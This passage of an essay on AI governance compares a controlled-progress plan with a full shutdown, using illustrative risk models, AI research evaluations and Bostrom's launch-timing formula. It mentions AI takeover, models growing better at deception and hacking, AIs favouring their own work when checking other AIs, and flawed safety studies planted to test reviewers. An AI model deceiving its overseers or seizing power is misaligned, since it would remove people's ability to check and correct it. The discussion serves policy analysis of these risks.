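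Plan S has a much simpler rule: nobody trains stronger AI until there is very strong agreement that it is safe. Lifland concedes that this makes the first phase harder to get wrong. The limit is also clear to everyone, whereas once governments have allowed some progress, a company can always ask for slightly more.

Better government decisions may not require stronger AI either. One supporter of Plan S points out that Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts, didn't need language models. The supporter thinks the main obstacle is that hardly anyone designs social media to help people reason.

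A deal's collapse could also be more dangerous after several years of AI progress. Companies would have the extra chips that Davidson warns about, and they would restart with AI much closer to superintelligence. If the deal failed in year five, there might be almost no time to use what researchers had learned.

### How the risks trade off

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on two risks, that the deal collapses and that officials overshoot by allowing AI that causes a catastrophe. Suppose a deal that lasts gives a 90 per cent chance of a good outcome under either plan. If it collapses after three years, the chance is 50 per cent under Plan A, because researchers have learned more, and 30 per cent under Plan S. These numbers are invented. If p is the chance of collapse and q is the chance of overshooting under Plan A, the chances of success are

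Plan A: (1 − q) × [0.9(1 − p) + 0.5p]

Plan S: 0.9(1 − p) + 0.3p

The table uses the two overshooting risks from the example of 40 decisions.

| Illustrative chance of a good outcome | 4% risk of overshooting | 18% risk of overshooting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk of collapse | Plan A 79%, Plan S 78% | Plan A 67%, Plan S 78% |
| 60% risk of collapse | Plan A 63%, Plan S 54% | Plan A 54%, Plan S 54% |

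Plan A is clearly better if deals are fragile and officials are careful, and Plan S is clearly better if deals are durable and officials make mistakes. In the other two cases, it is unclear which plan is better. If the risk of collapse is 37.5 per cent, the midpoint of Lifland's five-year estimate, Plan A does better as long as the risk of overshooting is below 10 per cent.

Lifland's guess that a shutdown would break down sooner favours Plan A. Raising only Plan S's risk of collapse from 60 to 70 per cent would reduce its chance of a good outcome from 54 to 48 per cent, so the two plans would no longer be tied.

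The most disputed assumption is probably that a collapsed Plan A leaves people better off than a collapsed Plan S. Someone who thinks AI can't help with the hard parts of alignment would use 30 per cent for both, in which case any risk of overshooting makes Plan S the better choice. Someone who mainly fears a faster race after a collapse might give Plan A the lower figure. Mowshowitz agrees with a critic that Plan A makes sense only if alignment is hard enough to require a deal but easy enough to solve before the deal collapses.

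The calculation also treats all bad outcomes alike. One supporter of Plan S thinks it might be slightly worse than Plan A at preventing extinction, but better at preventing a future in which people survive with hardly any share of the universe.

### What the two sides agreed on

In an online exchange about MIRI's draft treaty in 2025–26, a supporter of a shutdown listed the main disagreements, and a researcher from the AI Futures Project answered each one. Both expected people to build superintelligence eventually. The researcher also liked the idea, popular among shutdown supporters, of pausing until scientists could upload people or enhance human intelligence. The shutdown supporter thought the plans differed mainly in what people should do once they had the race under control.

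Several questions mattered less than they had seemed to. The researcher thought a superintelligence controlled by China would be worse than one controlled by a democracy, but would accept concessions to China if they made alignment more likely. Neither of them chose a plan because it would be easier to achieve politically. The researcher suspected a shutdown would be a little harder to achieve, but thought it might appeal more to people who dislike technology, because Plan A automates much of the economy.

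The politics may since have moved towards a shutdown. One commenter on *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* argues that recent momentum favours Plan S, and finds it abhorrent to hand control to AI in barely over a decade. Someone replied that a deal against all AI progress can't last for millennia. That is true, but it may not need to, since Lifland thinks even a very stable Plan S should aim for superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years.

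They also set aside the question of whether an AI that seized power might let people keep the Earth. The researcher would consider even that a catastrophe. The shutdown supporter suspected that hope for a benign takeover still made some people more willing to gamble. Another participant answered that if the only aim is to make a takeover less likely, the severity of a takeover can't affect which plan is better.

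Two large disagreements remained. One was about the risk that governments would abandon a deal, which they would have many chances to do over 30 years. This was the researcher's main reason for preferring Plan A. The other was about how close current alignment methods are to working. The researcher thought that years or decades of extra time would substantially improve the odds, and that only someone who considered current plans almost hopeless should reject Plan A. Many supporters of a shutdown do consider them almost hopeless.

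The researcher worried that a 30-year pause could be followed by very rapid progress. The shutdown supporter replied that any government able to choose the speed of progress could still choose a slow one. This is a good answer if the deal ends by agreement, but not if it collapses. The researcher also objected that the draft treaty would slow ordinary safety research, which seems a serious fault in an agreement meant to buy time for that research.

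### How much AI can help with research today

AI is most useful for research when a computer can check the result. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They are also improving at work that is hard to score, but still have clear weaknesses there. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research needs both skills, because it involves designing tests of whether a model is safe and noticing when an argument for its safety fails.

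Epoch AI tested models on its own work and judged them by the standards it applies to people. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

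Six newer models tested in November still failed to meet Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

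The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is an especially bad sign for Plan A, which relies on AIs to check other AIs. A high average score can be misleading, because a safety study that gets everything right except the main finding might score well and still lead officials to approve a dangerous model.

These results support the view that current AI is weakest at the hard parts of research, but they don't show that stronger AI would be too. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Claude Fable improved on its predecessor by 17 points. Epoch's work also isn't alignment research. And a model can save researchers a lot of time without being good enough to replace one.

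Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. If AI helps most with work that is easy to measure, it may currently be doing more to make models stronger than to make them safe. Officials under Plan A could assign the AIs to safety research and restrict new methods, but they couldn't make the AIs as good at safety research as they are at making models stronger.

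### What would change people's minds

Lifland says that if a deal were very unlikely to break down, he would consider the two plans close in value, and Plan S might be better. Evidence that similar agreements usually last would therefore move him towards a shutdown. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research calls for a more serious study of how often agreements fail and how an AI deal would differ from earlier ones. In the exchange about the draft treaty, the group's researcher mentioned a survey of how much extra time improves the chance of solving alignment. If respondents thought a few years would make little difference, a short-lived Plan A would be much less appealing.

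One supporter of Plan S named two developments that would make Plan A seem safer: a large fall in corruption in the American government after the 2028 election, and evidence that AI was helping the public reason better. People who doubt that AI can do alignment research would presumably want to see it produce an important result that experts had missed but could check.

Governments could also test the reviewers before relying on them, by having AIs write deliberately flawed safety studies and mixing these with honest ones. If reviewers caught nearly all of the flawed studies, the risk of overshooting would look smaller. If many got through while AI was still well below the level of top experts, continuing to that level would be reckless.

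METR's test-design task could provide another sign. If models began to design tests that METR's staff wanted to use while remaining poor at deception and hacking, that would be good evidence that AI can become useful for safety research before it becomes too dangerous to trust. If models improved at all three together, Plan S would look considerably better.

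## How the waiting ends and what it costs

Supporters of Plan A and Plan S both expect people to build superintelligence eventually, so somebody will have to decide when to stop waiting. The table compares four conditions for stopping.

| Proposal | When the waiting ends | Who decides | Who might gain by never deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be safe, and the public strongly supports it | Presumably governments, though the statement names nobody | Politicians who would take the blame for an accident |
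| Draft treaty | The executive council raises the limits, presumably after accepting a safety case | The United States and China, which must both agree | Whichever of the two prefers its present position |
| Plan A | Governments are very confident that researchers have solved alignment | Mainly the same two governments | Governments and companies that control the best permitted AI |
| Long reflection | Moral views converge, or people settle on a compromise | Humanity as a whole, by no fixed procedure | People whose influence depends on the debate continuing |

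Scientific agreement is a less objective test than it sounds, because it depends on who counts as a scientist and how much risk they accept. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and the other 100 at 30 per cent. Nine in ten agree on a low figure, but the average is 3.9 per cent, a very large risk to take with everyone's life. Many of the researchers would also work for companies that wanted to restart. Requiring public support helps, because voters can refuse the risk even if they can't judge a safety case.

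Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to raise the limits. If the halt had an expiry date, either country could end it by refusing to renew it. Expiry dates seem better suited to emergency powers than to the halt, because ending the halt too early could be irreversible.

Plan A's standard is demanding but vague. Nobody can measure the risk of launching superintelligence through repeated trials, so confidence would have to come from theory, weaker systems and safety cases that AIs had helped to write. Insisting on certainty would mean waiting forever. *What is existential security* quotes Ord, who similarly calls zero existential risk "an impossible target" and thinks that aiming for it may backfire. If the risk started at 1 per cent a century and fell by a tenth every century, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent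 chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A council could use the same reasoning to accept a small risk once, if superintelligence would then help keep later risks falling.

Moral convergence is the hardest condition to check. People may agree because they have heard better arguments, or because dissenters have learned to keep quiet, and a survey might not show the difference.

Even honest leaders might keep postponing the decision. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but balks at the edge. A government might sincerely plan to restart in 2045, feel the danger much more closely when 2045 arrives, and choose 2055 instead. Successive leaders could also postpone forever without any of them being inconsistent. Those who are neither very old nor very ill have good personal reasons to wait a few decades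 for safer AI, and by then new leaders may be in the same position. Competition would usually prevent this, so Bostrom worries most about a single dominant actor, or an international body that can choose the date freely.

### How a temporary arrangement could become permanent

The people who enforce a halt would gain an interest in continuing it. An inspectorate with 50,000 employees would also be the main source of evidence on whether inspections were still needed. It could protect itself by investigating people who campaign to end the halt, using the powers it was given to search for covert projects. Governments could reduce this danger by having a separate body, with its own staff and budget, review whether the halt was still necessary.

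Habits of caution could have the same effect without anyone abusing power. Bostrom thinks a pause that officials adopt for technical reasons is less likely to become permanent than one that follows a mass movement against AI, because such a movement might make the idea of superintelligence shameful. He is probably right, but countries would give up so much under a moratorium that they may never agree to one without a mass movement. He also thinks a worldwide ban is more likely to become permanent than a national one, since nobody outside it could continue the work.

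The most durable lock-in would probably come from a group that controlled the only strong AI. Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died, officials changed their minds or soldiers refused to shoot. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these weaknesses. An institution could store a detailed digital record of its values, keep copies in many places, and have loyal AIs interpret and enforce them. It might keep five copies and correct any that differed from the majority each year. If each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption per year, the annual chance of losing the majority would be about one in 100,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if no outside power could defeat it.

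The argument assumes that the AIs reliably pursue the values their makers give them, so this danger increases as alignment improves. This danger is a reason to use human inspectors where possible, even though a halt that depends on people is easier to break.

Some readers of *The Precipice* asked Ord whether reaching safety might itself require irreversible choices, such as much heavier policing. His preference for a few binding rules over a world government partly answers this. So does his rejection of zero risk as a goal, because a society that accepts some risk can do without the most intrusive surveillance. But any ban on superintelligence still needs an enforcer stronger than the people who want to break it, and those people may become stronger as technology improves.

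### Waiting for smarter people

Some supporters of a long halt would use it to raise human intelligence, so that more capable people could solve alignment or decide what to do next. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the world through the transition. This would be a far smaller project than enhancing the whole population.

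The simplest method is to select embryos. A fertility clinic tests several embryos from the same couple and implants the one whose genes predict the highest intelligence. If the genetic score explains 10 per cent of the variation in IQ test results across a population, its standard deviation among these embryos is about √0.05 × 15, or 3.4 IQ points, because siblings have about half the population's genetic variance. The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of around 5 points. Real scores tend to be less accurate between siblings, which would reduce the gain. Selection might help a child slightly at school, but it wouldn't produce alignment researchers far more capable than today's.

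Advocates expect much more from editing many genes at once, or from several rounds of selection in the laboratory before any child is born. One advocate thinks that in the first generation such methods could very probably add two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points, and quite possibly three to six. If test scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores at least three standard deviations above average, and about one in a billion scores at least six above.

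No one has tested gains of that size. The advocate's main doubt is whether genetic effects that add up within the normal range would keep adding up far beyond it. Genes that raise intelligence may also affect health or personality, and editing mistakes could harm a child for life.

The method is also slow because children have to grow up. If it were ready in 2036, children born a year later would turn 25 in 2062. At the rates Lifland estimates, most agreements would have collapsed by then. Enhancing adults would be faster, but a researcher who once proposed editing adults' brain cells now calls that proposal very overoptimistic without major breakthroughs in editing and delivery. Some people have higher hopes for brain implants, though one of the *AI 2040* writers doubts that these will raise intelligence by three or four standard deviations.

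Greater intelligence wouldn't guarantee better values. The enhanced people might favour their own interests, or refuse to do the job others had created them for. Research on enhancement could still be a good use of a long halt, but if the halt couldn't end until enhancement succeeded, its end would depend on a technology that may not work.

### What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing might save most of them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He counts only people who are already alive, and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.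 If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise average life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone was above 97 per cent.

Waiting a while can be better than either, because safety research lowers the risk. The basic timing model has four variables:

- p is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which research reduces that chance.
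- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

The waiting time that gives people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once.

If the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243, or about 2.68. Dividing its logarithm, 0.987, by 0.105 gives a wait of 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, but 21 per cent of the people in the model have died of other causes. The average person can expect about 910 more years, compared with 700 after an immediate launch. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to about 2 per cent but reduce the average to about 670 years, because more than half the people would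 die before the launch.

The table gives more results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

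Long waits make sense in this model only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during a wait that brings little benefit, and if research moves very fast, the wait can end soon.

However, the constant death rate overstates how many people would die during the wait. If one person in 40 died each year, about 200 million people would die annually, more than three times the real number. Using today's death rate of about 0.76 per cent in the same formula lengthens the wait in the worked example from 9.4 to about 20 years. On Bostrom's other assumptions, the best figure is probably between the two, because today's population would age during the wait and die at a higher rate.

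The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the worked example, someone who can expect to live eight more years should want an immediate launch, while someone who can expect 60 should prefer to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

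Other changes to the assumptions matter less. The 9.4-year wait becomes 11.3 years if people discount future years of life by 3 per cent annually, and 6.7 years if life after the launch is also twice as good. But the wait gets much shorter if safety research speeds up once the finished system exists. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first few months, at 25 per cent for the next year, and more slowly after that. An initial risk of 50 per cent then justifies a pause of only 1.3 years. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and pausing just before using it widely, much as Alexander would have a company save its delay for last. Bostrom's advice is good only if people can study such a system without losing control of it, which supporters of a moratorium doubt.

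If nobody knows the initial risk, the best plan is to set a rule for ending the pause based on safety test results, rather than a fixed date. Compared with a fixed date, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. This is a good argument against a halt that must last exactly 25 years whatever researchers find, but it is weaker if the tests are poor or leaders would ignore bad results.

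Pandemics and wars make waiting more dangerous. Bostrom thinks AI just short of superintelligence could make both more likely, for example by helping people design germs. In one scenario with an 80 per cent initial risk, the best pause would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years if the death rate doubled once such AI existed. It would rise to 18 years if medicine instead gave everyone a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death.

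The losses from waiting therefore depend on what people can still do in the meantime. AI at the level of top experts would work on medicine during Plan A's pause, and the draft treaty allows narrow AI for drug discovery, so both plans would keep some of the medical benefits. Bostrom doesn't expect a quick fall in death rates, though, because new treatments need clinical trials and then years to reach most patients.

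### Counting people who are not yet born

A much longer delay looks worthwhile if we count future generations. If humanity could last a billion years, ten years is one hundred-millionth of its future. Assuming each year of that future is worth about the same, a ten-year delay would be justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in 100 million. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

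The wait still has a limit, because something else might end humanity first. Suppose pandemics, wars and other dangers together have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove them. If that figure replaces the ordinary death rate in the formula, and m₁ is zero, the wait in the worked example becomes about 38 years. With a 1 per cent chance each year, it falls to about 17. These risks are invented, but they show why someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival should also care how dangerous the waiting period is.

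One critic argues that the usual case for delay treats AI too much like an asteroid, which could end all intelligent life. AIs that replaced people might instead build a civilisation of their own. If those AIs could be happy or have interests that mattered, a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible whoever has it, would not count the whole future as lost. The critic suspects that many supporters of delay really value the human species for its own sake, which is a legitimate moral view but needs its own defence.

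The objection shows that the argument about future generations is missing a step, but it doesn't show that AIs would create as much value as people. They might have no experiences, or pursue things that hardly anyone would value. On the billion-year calculation, even if the AIs' future were worth 90 per cent as much on average, losing the other 10 per cent would outweigh a ten-year delay. The critic replies that it could just as easily be worth more, so nobody should assume a loss. The disagreement is about whether people have good reason to expect worse values from AIs. Several readers think they do. One argues that future people would inherit far more of today's genes and culture than AIs would, and that people have obligations to the next generation and no right to trade away its influence.

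The critic also compares two imaginary endings. In one, everybody alive enjoys a century of utopia before dying painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the world. In the other, everybody suffers for two years and dies, and new humans replace them. Most people would probably choose the first, but this may be because it involves so much less suffering, not because they don't mind humanity disappearing.

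The critic thinks delay is hard to justify if only people alive today count. A ten-year pause that halved a 2 per cent risk would save 1 per cent of them on average. In those ten years about 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent, would die of other causes. The comparison rests on the very optimistic assumption that AI could have saved all of them. On that assumption, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A 2 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year drops by only 0.2 points in the first year, but a 50 per cent risk drops by 5 points. Even people who care only about those now alive could therefore favour several years of delay if they think the danger is large and research can reduce it.
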